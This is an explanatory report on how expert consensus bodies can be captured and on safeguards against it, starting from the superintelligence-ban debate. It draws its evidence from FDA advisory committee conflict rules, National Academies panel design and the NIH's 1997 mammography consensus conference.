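# Institutional safeguards against capture of expert consensus bodies

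## How an expert body can be captured

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at practically every mental task. The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the second is strong support from the public. The early signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have signed since, by the institute's count. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*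 (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's own poll agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety.

The first condition leaves a decision to experts but does not name a body to declare the consensus, give a voting rule, or set a standard of evidence for "safely" or "controllably". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the arguments that followed. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said he would not have commented on a flat "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until proven safe" part troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition but not of a statute, because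 a minister or a court has to know whose judgment would lift the ban.

Later proposals specify some of what the Statement leaves open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, quotes the Statement's conditions in its introduction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how such a treaty might end, and suggests that the signatory states could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limits once the council approves. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would create a federal agency advised by a board of AI experts, and would require developers of other advanced systems to get federal approval before deployment. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the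 bill unlikely to pass. A British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would let a minister decide which precautions to require. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government will not support it.

### Why a verdict is worth capturing

An expert consensus body is a panel that gives a collective judgement on a technical question. Governments treat that judgement as the state of knowledge, or it triggers a decision. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the international model from the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), founded in 1955, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. UNSCEAR only assesses the risks of radiation,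 while other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, turn its findings into standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with shielding the scientists from political pressure.

An expert body's verdict can change what people argue about even when it has no legal force. Velasco and colleagues write that much of the global debate over genetically modified crops moved from safety to ethics, economics and governance after the World Health Organization and the US National Academies endorsed the finding that approved GM crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones.

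Giving an expert body's findings legal force raises the stakes. Under the Statement's condition, the finding itself would lift the ban, so nothing would separate the assessment from the decision. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a milder regime on 30 November 2026, with independent safety tests and a government power to block models that fail them. Eleven days earlier, he had been at the Nasdaq ahead of his company's expected stock market listing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A finding of "safe" or "unsafe" would matter financially to such a company's shareholders. Delay also costs money: its rival OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause that September as a reason for common standards, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human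 control* (2026).

### Five points of entry

An expert body is captured when a party with a stake in its verdict controls that verdict by means other than evidence and argument. A company that persuades a panel with good data has not captured it. The older idea of regulatory capture concerns agencies and legislatures. George Stigler, the economist who formalised it, held that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts. Capture does not require bribery. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a cultural form, which works through one side's intellectual or ideological dominance, and suggests that popularity on social media may give some scientists a hold over policymakers.

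There are five points at which an interested party can get a grip.

An expert body can be captured from the outset by the way its question is framed. UNSCEAR's mandate excludes economic effects, technological benefits and policy options, so the committee cannot weigh a technology's benefits against its harms, however much its members know. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected harms of AI, draws on the political scientist Deborah Stone for the general point that defining a problem is a political act. Definitions of superintelligence have begun to diverge. Sanders and Casar would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than the Statement's, while ControlAI considers whether a system could seriously damage British security by getting round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Among developers, OpenAI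 wants the first industry-wide threshold to depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and suggests perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one measure. A panel that adopted this question could answer yes without ever considering the larger question of whether the model is safe.

The choice of members can determine an expert body's verdict before anyone meets. The appointing authority, the official or institution that chooses the members and sets their question, is often a government. States nominate the experts of both UNSCEAR and the IPCC, for example. The choice matters unusually much in AI because prominent people in the field disagree so widely. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, told the makers of TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence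 built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". The same report quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. "Broad scientific consensus" would mean something quite different on a panel of people who think like Scher than on a panel of people who think like LeCun. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would bypass both the laboratories and national governments with a citizens' assembly, whose organisers usually draw the members by lot.

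Even well-chosen members can judge only the evidence they receive. Private companies hold much of the evidence a panel on AI would need, and Velasco and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to access. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this information gap between industry and regulator among the conditions that make AI prone to capture. A developer could mislead the panel without falsifying any test results, by choosing which ones to hand over. Amodei's proposal would partly address this by having evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access".

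Assessing how far members agree is more than a formality. Under the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2011), the committee that rules on members' conflicts should reach consensus, but if it cannot and the matter is urgent, the chair may take the final decision, "having regard to the weight of opinion". One person may therefore both judge where the committee's opinion lies and make the decision.

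The last point at which capture can occur is the decision to publish, ignore or override the result. All 195 governments in the IPCC's process approve its Summaries for Policymakers line by line, which Velasco and colleagues think wins political support and lets governments stress or soften points in the text. Governments can also reject a finished report, as the United States, Canada and Australia did with an international assessment of agricultural science that criticised industrial farming. More than 400 experts had worked on it between 2005 and 2008. ControlAI's bill would require the minister to "have regard to" the best available scientific evidence when setting precautions for developers, which is a good deal weaker than being bound by an expert verdict.

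### Capture in two directions

Stigler thought of industry as the captor, and a developer that wants its technology declared safe early fits his theory well. A panel on AI safety would also attract people who want it never to declare AI safe. Some would be convinced that the technology is lethal, and others would want to protect their livelihoods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that any central AI regulator would face pressure from education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, all of which AI threatens economically. A developer might even want the panel to approve its own systems and hold back its competitors'. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, established firms often promote standards modelled on their own practices, knowing that competitors will struggle to comply.

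One reader of thezvi's post feared an endless "not yet" and asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in. His complaint was about moral panics, so it applies more to public buy-in. But the scientific condition has the same weakness if members read it as a demand for proof. thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for an acceptable level of risk. A member who holds out for proof could therefore vote no indefinitely in good faith. This is capture only if an interested party put the member there for that purpose, which outsiders can't tell from the vote itself.

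The obvious defence against a premature "safe" is a supermajority rule, which sets the bar higher than a simple majority, for instance at two thirds or three quarters of the votes. Suppose a panel of *n* members declares a system safe only if at least *q* of them vote for it. The blocking minority, the smallest number who can prevent the verdict, is then *n* − *q* + 1. For a panel of 20:

| Rule | Votes needed for "safe" | Blocking minority |
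|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 7 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 6 |
| Nine tenths | 18 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 21, so each extra vote the rule requires for an early "safe" verdict means one fewer is needed for a permanent "not yet". Neither side has to supply all its votes itself, because some members will agree with it anyway. Under the three-quarters rule, if 12 members honestly think a system is safe, a developer needs to win three more by other means. If 16 think so, an opponent can block the verdict by getting its own people into two of those seats.

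The effect of a deadlocked panel depends on the default. Under the Statement, the prohibition stays in place if the panel cannot agree, so anyone who opposes lifting it wins by blocking the vote. If developers were free to proceed until a panel found a danger, requiring a supermajority for that finding would protect the developers instead. "Broad" consensus suggests a high threshold but gives no number, and the number a drafter picks will affect which kind of capture is easier.

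### Conflict of interest and bias

An expert may seem unfit to judge an AI system's safety because of a conflict of interest or because of bias. The IPCC policy, which governments last amended in 2024, distinguishes the two clearly enough to use here. A conflict of interest is a current interest, financial, professional or otherwise, that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Bias is a strongly held view on the issue. Someone who believes the view is correct and stands to gain nothing personally from it has no conflict. By this test, a shareholder in an AI company has a conflict of interest, while a professor who has argued for years that AI will kill everyone has a bias.

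The IPCC manages bias by seating authors with different perspectives on the same team, but members with a conflict of interest must resolve it, for instance by selling an investment or withdrawing from related discussions. In exceptional circumstances, an author with an unresolvable conflict may stay if their contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, provided that the committee publicly discloses the conflict and its reasons for the exception. Applying the remedy for conflict to bias would make little sense, because a panel that excluded everyone with a strong view on superintelligence would lose many of the people who have studied it longest.

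The policy counts professional interests as possible conflicts, but it also says that a conflict exists where someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from the outcome. This leaves it unclear whether a scientist whose reputation rests on one answer has a conflict. The policy also covers only current interests. A pending job application counts but the possibility of applying later does not, so an academic who hopes to join an AI laboratory next year would not have to declare that hope.

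### The five safeguards

Excluding people with conflicts of interest guards against capture through the choice of members. It keeps those who stand to gain from a particular verdict off the panel, or out of decisions that affect their interests.

Balanced panels include people who represent the main opposing views or interests, which limits how far an appointing authority can skew the panel. Selection by lot draws members or assessors at random from a defined pool of eligible people, so the authority does not choose the individuals.

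In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and state beforehand what each possible result would mean for their views. This protects the framing of the question and the supply of evidence from capture, because neither side controls them alone.

Competitive review has a second team argue for a different reading of the same evidence, as in the CIA's 1976 Team B exercise. A red team's job is instead to find faults. Competitive review protects the evidence stage, where one group of analysts could otherwise decide alone what the evidence shows.

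A registered evidence standard is a public statement of what will count as sufficient evidence, made before anyone has seen the evidence. It fixes the framing of the question, so that neither a developer nor an opponent can change how much evidence is required after seeing the results.

None of the five sets the number of votes needed for a consensus, and none stops a government from ignoring the answer. Both points of entry are left to whoever writes the law that sets up the body.

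## Excluding members with financial conflicts: FDA drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and it asks committees of outside experts to vote on some of its harder decisions. Many of the best-qualified experts also take money from the companies whose products they would judge. The agency has mainly responded by excluding these experts, with some exceptions. Because the committees vote in public, researchers have been able to check how the experts who were allowed to take part voted.

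### Who sits and who may vote

The FDA relies on more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Most members are clinicians or biomedical researchers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) explain in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the law also requires a consumer representative, and that the FDA has appointed a patient representative since 1991. There is also a nonvoting industry representative.

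Standing members serve fixed terms, while temporary members join for a single meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008) examined 83 meetings from 2004 and 2006 and found that temporary members made up 42% of the 1,218 participants. The FDA therefore picks many of the panel's members when it already knows which product is under review.

FDA drug committees usually vote on whether the agency should approve a drug, or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the agency, but the FDA's action matched the committee's advice in 262 of 298 cases (88%) between 2010 and 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The sponsor, the company applying for approval, therefore has a strong interest in who votes.

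Before each meeting, members complete a confidential form on their investments, jobs, patents and research grants, and on any consulting or paid speaking in the past 12 months. FDA staff sort the reported interests into two kinds. A direct financial interest falls under section 208 of the federal criminal code, which bars the member from taking part unless the agency grants a waiver. A looser tie that might only make the member look partial falls under section 502 of the government's ethics rules, and the agency can still authorise the member to take part. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now runs a consumer advocacy group, told the agency that it can waive a conflict if the interest is remote or minor, or if its need for the member's expertise is great enough (*Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, 2024).

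The public learns much more about section 208 waivers than about section 502 authorisations. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must post each section 208 waiver online, normally at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size of the financial interest and the agency's reasons. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the FDA has never posted a section 502 authorisation, although it issues them at 27% of meetings. The Federation of American Scientists describes a meeting on TriClip, a heart-valve device made by Abbott, at which ten members had financial ties to the company. All ten judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the public had not heard about the ties when the FDA approved the device.

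### The rules from 2007 to 2026

Until 2007, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. It could allow people with smaller holdings to serve. That year, the agency drafted guidance that would lower the ceiling for all financial conflicts to $50,000. This could rule out a significant portion of existing members, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2007).

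Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Under the U.S. Code at the time, members could not take part if the committee's advice could affect their own finances or those of their immediate family. The FDA could grant a waiver only if the committee needed "essential expertise", and it could let the expert vote or limit them to discussion.

The Act also capped the exceptions. The FDA had to calculate the share of seats at its 2007 meetings that had gone to people with an exception, then keep the rate at or below 95% of that share in 2008, 90% in 2009, and so on down to 75% in 2012. For example, if 16 of every 100 seats had gone to people with an exception in 2007, no more than 12 could in 2012. Every exception counted equally toward the cap, whatever the financial tie behind it.

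In 2012, Congress repealed the 2007 bar, the "essential expertise" test and the cap. Section 208 still restricted members from voting on their own investments. In place of the cap, Congress required the FDA to recruit more widely and to report each year how many people it had lost to conflicts of interest. At least every 180 days, the FDA must ask outside groups, including product developers, to suggest members. Companies under review can therefore put names forward, although the FDA makes the choice.

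The 2012 law also required the FDA to publish guidance on how it handles interests that fall short of a disqualifying conflict. In March 2026, more than 13 years later, GAO found that the FDA had not finalised this guidance or posted the method it was using in the meantime. The agency also does not say how it screens the guest speakers it invites. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the FDA treats similar lesser ties alike, although anyone can now read why it waived a particular conflict.

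In April 2025, Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, made a more visible change by limiting when drug company employees could serve as committee members. The FDA kept exceptions for seats required by law and for rare cases in which only a company employee has the needed expertise. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* predicted little effect, because a 1997 law requires most of the industry members, who already had no vote.

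### Do conflicted members vote differently?

Long before his testimony, Lurie had tested what would happen if the FDA removed everyone with a conflict. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a study in the medical journal JAMA, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant had declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. The transcripts recorded only 22 recusals, about 1% of committee members' appearances.

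The researchers could compare votes with declared interests for 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. They then recounted the votes without the conflicted members. At the 43 meetings where conflicted members had voted, excluding them made the margin less favourable to the drug in 31 cases (by a median of three votes), made it more favourable in eight, and left it unchanged in four, but did not reverse the result of any vote.

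The shrinking margins are weaker evidence of bias than they look. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them leaves 9–0, which counts as three votes less favourable even though everyone agreed. Up to half of the committee votes in this analysis were unanimously in favour.

A better test compares members who heard the same evidence at the same meeting. In non-unanimous votes, members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely as their unconflicted colleagues to support the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60% of unconflicted members voted yes, about 66% of conflicted members would too. Lurie has since called the relationship "small".

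Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, even though self-interest should have led them to oppose it. In a simulation where these members voted like their colleagues, they cast about 29.5 votes in favour. They actually cast 36, just outside the range that chance would explain. For ties to the sponsor, the estimate was 0.74, but it was based on 11 meetings, and its interval of 0.39 to 1.39 was too wide to show whether these members were more or less likely to vote in favour. Lurie and colleagues suggest that FDA screening may have reduced conflicts with sponsors more than conflicts with competitors, or that any industry tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. If the second explanation is right, excluding people for their ties would remove some voters who favour industry but leave others who share that attitude and have no ties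 to declare.

Conflicted votes did decide the outcome of a 2005 meeting, just outside the study period, on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the FDA had excluded the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. In the main study, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, and excluding conflicted members could not plausibly have reversed those. Conflicted members can change the outcome when the rest of the committee is divided, which is also when a company would most want them there.

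*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column below converts them to probabilities for a hypothetical question on which a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

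| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The third row fits the gap of about ten percentage points that she later reported at a conference, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She also said there that members who did research for several competitors in the same drug class voted no differently from members with no ties.

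"Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media. Someone who advises only the sponsor has an obvious reason to favour it, while a researcher who runs trials for four rival companies has no obvious reason to favour any one of them. A rule based only on whether a tie exists treats the two alike, and a rule that counts ties treats the researcher as worse. The 2007 cap on waivers treated them alike, because a waiver for either used up the same amount of the FDA's allowance. Excluding the researcher is also likely to be the greater loss, since anyone who has worked on several drugs in a class can compare them.

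Her figures do not establish the cause. A company presumably invites people onto its advisory board who already think well of its drug, so members may have held that opinion before they joined. For someone choosing a panel, the tie is a warning either way. But if the opinion came first, a person who favored the drug and had never been paid by the company could cast the same vote. The 1.16 for members with ties on both sides is also an estimate with a margin of error, so it does not prove that they have no lean.

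Later research has not settled the size of the effect. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence linking members' conflicts to their votes. One study that Lurie worked on at the FDA found no association for section 502 ties, though he says it lacked the statistical power to be conclusive.

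All these studies cover only the people whom the FDA allowed to participate. In his testimony, Lurie said that the agency had, in his experience, recused more members for conflicts than it had granted waivers to, and that the recused members' conflicts may well have been worse. He compared judging the system by its waivers to judging a sieve by what slips through. A small effect of conflicts among the remaining members may mean that the screening works.

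### The price in expertise

The strongest argument against exclusion is that companies and regulators want the same people. FDA staff and former committee members told GAO in 2008 that the agency sought the same leading experts whom industry wanted for its research. A Searle Civil Justice Institute task force also started from the problem that the qualifications that make someone attractive to a committee often create ties to drug companies.

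Excluding experts with financial conflicts affects small fields most. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)*, the consultant Jim DiBiasi asks whether the FDA should categorically exclude a rare-disease specialist for helping to lead a trial, even if she is one of the few experts in the world on the condition. Exclusion can also leave a committee without relevant expertise on a common disease. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart and blood vessels. No cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

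Vacancies reached 24% in the 2012 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, just as Congress was preparing to lift the cap. The FDA had trouble finding unconflicted experts both before 2007 and after 2012, so the cap does not fully explain the vacancies. Paperwork accounts for some of them. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members in 2024, and 82% found the conflict process too demanding, largely because they had to repeat the same forms when nothing had changed. Some had left because of it. Admitting more conflicted experts would not fix that problem, since they would have to fill in the forms too.

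Critics of waivers reply that the FDA could avoid most conflicts by searching harder for members without them. GAO's 2008 report partly supports them. Officials generally considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit, but it reaches only people the existing members know, and the auditors concluded that broader outreach might have eased the shortage. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or fewer, and took this as a sign that "assiduous effort" could produce panels largely free of them. Several studies in Gentilini and colleagues' review also suggest that conflicts among members became less common after the 2007 Act, so the committees could evidently manage with fewer.

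The comparison between committees is less persuasive than the other two points. The range in rates, from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the one for anaesthetics, may reflect how much company money each field receives as well as how hard anyone searched. A wider search should work in a field with hundreds of specialists, but it cannot find more experts on a disease that only four people study. In such cases, a non-voting waiver like those the 2007 Act allowed seems the better compromise, because the committee can hear from the specialist without giving them a vote.

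In September 2026, the FDA widened its search for members by opening a nationwide drive to fill vacancies across its committees (FDA, 2026). People may nominate themselves, and the agency asks for candidates who have relevant expertise and can give objective advice.

### What exclusion cannot reach

Long before the 2007 Act, a 1992 review for the FDA, in the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, treated "intellectual bias" in these committees as a separate problem from financial conflict. A doctor who has watched patients improve on an experimental drug may sincerely believe in it, and selling her shares in the company would not remove that bias.

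Financial expectations are just as hard to detect. The disclosure form covers interests that members hold, have held or are negotiating, but not a contract that someone hopes to get next year. The IPCC's policy has the same gap. The form also omits a specialist's general dependence on industry. A researcher who needs companies to fund trials has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even in a year when no company is paying.

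Money can also reach a member through an organisation. Kanter (who earlier published as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded, and at 11% the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Members should report such links on the FDA's disclosure form, but the relevant section is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up only about 2% of the form. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently. Makary's 2025 directive limited the role of company employees and promised patients and caregivers a stronger voice, which could give more influence to people with these indirect ties.

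People who testify during the public part of a committee meeting do not have to disclose conflicts of interest. PharmaVoice reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham found speakers had voluntarily disclosed a conflict in 43% of 1,481 public testimonies. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high among speakers with financial conflicts as among those without. A committee with no conflicted members may still hear from speakers whose travel the sponsor paid for.

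The FDA has more control over the verdict than any committee member. It writes the questions, and in a survey covered in HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, one member wanted it to write them "without steering the vote to the answer they want". It can also write the briefing papers with the drug's sponsor. A congressional investigation found it had done this nine times, including for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which it later approved against its committee's advice. Lurie objects that committees meet partly because the agency and the company may read the data differently, and a joint document can hide the disagreement.

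The FDA can also choose not to consult its committees. They met on only 15 days in 2025, down 63%, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. Makary instead held "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. Public Citizen's newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, complained that FDA leaders had hand-picked the panellists and paid too little attention to their conflicts. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had also dismissed an entire committee of vaccine advisers at another agency. The conflict rules did not prevent any of this, because they govern who may sit on a committee, not whether the government has to consult one.

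Makary's successor, Kyle Diamantas, has restored the routine use of committees. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported in July that seven members of the panel due to consider peptides had ties to peptide businesses.

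## Balanced panels and neutral juries: the National Academies and the NIH

Excluding experts who stand to gain from a verdict does not exclude those who have already made up their minds. The National Academies, a private body that advises the US government on science, include experts with strong views on their panels and try to balance them against one another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, ran a programme from 1977 to 2013 that kept such experts off its panels and had them testify instead.

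### How the Academies build a committee

An Academies study starts with a written statement of task, which staff work out with the sponsors. The National Academies once explained that this statement also determines what expertise and perspectives the committee needs. A sponsor therefore has some influence over the committee's balance before anyone has suggested members.

Staff then collect names from a wide range of sources and recommend a slate. Several levels of management review it, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional version, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016).

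The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) requires candidates to disclose their finances and their opinions but treats the two differently, much as the IPCC does. A current financial conflict disqualifies a candidate unless the Academies cannot find an available person with the needed expertise and no conflict, in which case they must publish the conflict. Investments worth less than $15,000 do not count as conflicts. A strong opinion does not disqualify a candidate who remains open to new information that could change it, but the Academies may need to add members with contrasting views. Members also disclose business ties from the past five years and any public statements in that time that took a position on an issue central to the study.

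The public has 20 days to comment on the provisional slate, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Few other bodies invite such comments. The National Academies' *Models for Composing an Advisory Committee* (2017) compared 11 federal committees and found only one that published its candidates' names for comment before appointing them. A National Academies committee also discusses its own composition in closed session at its first meeting, and the National Academies finalize appointments only after considering that discussion.

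The committee also drafts its findings in private, to keep them "free from outside influences", in the words of the National Academy of Engineering. Outside experts then review the draft without the committee knowing who they are. The National Academies ask them whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a volunteer monitor judges whether the committee has answered the reviewers, and nobody else outside the National Academies sees the report until it passes review.

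Closed meetings protect members from lobbying but also give critics something to attack. In July 2026, three Republican chairmen in Congress demanded documents that the Academies were withholding as confidential. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation*, they said that until they received the documents, the public should "carefully evaluate" the findings under investigation.

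### The NIH's jury

NIH likened its panels to "a scientific court or jury". Panellists could not work for the government, have a financial interest in the topic or be advocates on it, and NIH limited what they could have published about it. Unlike an ordinary jury, the panels were made up mostly of doctors and researchers from the same field or a neighbouring one. Panellists served without a fee.

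By the 2000s, the programme followed a timetable that NIH laid out for its organisers. About a month before the conference, the panel met for a day to go through an independent review of the literature and summaries of the speakers' talks. At the conference, experts with differing views presented their data in public and took questions. The panel then withdrew to write a draft. On the last morning, the chair read the draft aloud and the audience commented on it, which left the panel about three hours to revise it before a press conference. The panel spent the first 10 or 15 minutes of that time on a press release that NIH staff had written.

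NIH wanted the whole panel to agree, but a single member could not block a verdict, because dissenters could publish a minority statement instead. Only two of 102 conferences had produced one before January 1997.

### What composition does to a verdict

Both designs assume that the choice of members affects the answer. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this using its own method for deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate. In this method, a panel of doctors rates the procedure from 1 to 9 for each of a long list of hypothetical patients, weighing its likely benefits against its risks.

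*Group Judgments of Appropriateness* (Leape et al., 1992) compared doctors who perform a procedure with doctors who do not, and found that those who perform it were more likely to call it appropriate. This does not show which group was right. A surgeon has seen more of an operation's results than other doctors have, but also earns a living from it and has presumably spent years believing that it works.

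In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle and colleagues (1998) set up three nine-member panels to rate operations that restore blood flow to the heart, and three more to rate hysterectomy. The panels for each procedure had the same mix of specialties but different members. Specialty societies nominated the experts, and the researchers drew members at random within each specialty. Any two heart panels agreed on whether an operation was inappropriate in at least 94% of the hypothetical cases. For hysterectomy, agreement ranged from 70% to 88%.

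The heart panels' agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they considered few of the operations inappropriate. Two panels that each rejected 5% of cases at random would agree about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore also reported kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.52 for the heart operations and 0.51 for hysterectomy. When they applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients, the share of operations that counted as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's.

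Two equally good panels, honestly appointed, could therefore reach quite different verdicts. Because panels vary so much, a single verdict would not reveal whether a dishonest appointing authority had tilted the mix of specialties toward the answer it wanted.

### Mammograms for women in their forties

*Between Bench and Bedside* (2018), a history of the NIH programme, describes it as an unusual attempt at depoliticisation. In January 1997, the programme took up mammography for women in their forties, which was already a political question. The National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH responsible for cancer research, had stopped recommending regular mammograms for this age group in 1993. The institute's own advisory board had refused to back that change and passed its own resolution by 14 votes to 1, according to The Cancer Letter's *Five decades of controversy over mammography for younger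 women*. Richard Klausner, who became the institute's director after the 1993 change, told a Senate subcommittee in *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49* that he had asked for the 1997 conference because of new data, mainly from Sweden.

For NIH's statement *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), 32 experts presented evidence to a panel of 12 and an audience of 1,100. The panel relied mainly on eight randomised trials. In the first seven years, women who were offered screening were about as likely to die of breast cancer as women who were not. After ten years or more, the combined data pointed to a 16% reduction in those deaths (confidence interval 2% to 28%).

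The benefit looks much smaller when expressed as a number of women. The panel estimated that regularly screening 10,000 women would extend about four lives, or one for every 2,500 women screened. As many as 3,000 of the 10,000 would have an abnormal mammogram during the decade, but most of those results would be false alarms because only about 200 would develop breast cancer in their forties. Radiation from the mammograms might cause one additional death, though the panel thought the true figure could be zero or much higher. It concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties. It said each woman should decide for herself, and insurers should pay if she chose to have them.

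The draft was unanimous, but Klausner publicly disagreed with it at the conference, according to Cancer Network's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor*. Press accounts called him "shocked". Daniel Kopans, a radiologist who favoured screening, complained in Diagnostic Imaging's *Discord over breast screening continues* that the panel had "essentially ignored all the latest data". His complaint seems overstated, at least about the final statement, which does report the longer follow-up.

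Klausner's estimate of the benefit was almost the same as the panel's. The Epidemiology Monitor reported that he put the reduction in deaths at about 15%, or more than 1,600 lives saved among the women in their forties who would be diagnosed with breast cancer that year. The panel had described a similar effect as one life saved for every 2,500 women screened. He and the panel disagreed mainly about whether a benefit of that size justified recommending screening to all women in their forties.

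The organisers had not asked the panel for such a recommendation. Their five questions covered the size of the benefits and risks, how these varied among women, and what research should come next. To advise all women, the panel had to weigh a few lives saved against a great many false alarms. People with no stake in mammography may read the trials more fairly, but their neutrality gives them no special authority over that trade-off. *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Advisory Committee Members* (Moy, 2005) quotes the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro on a related point, that how much certainty to require before acting is "a question of policy, not of science".

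In the following weeks, two of the panel's 12 members withdrew their full support and wrote a minority report, arguing that the majority had overemphasised the risks and that all women in their forties should have mammograms. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two members had reconsidered the evidence or given way to the criticism.

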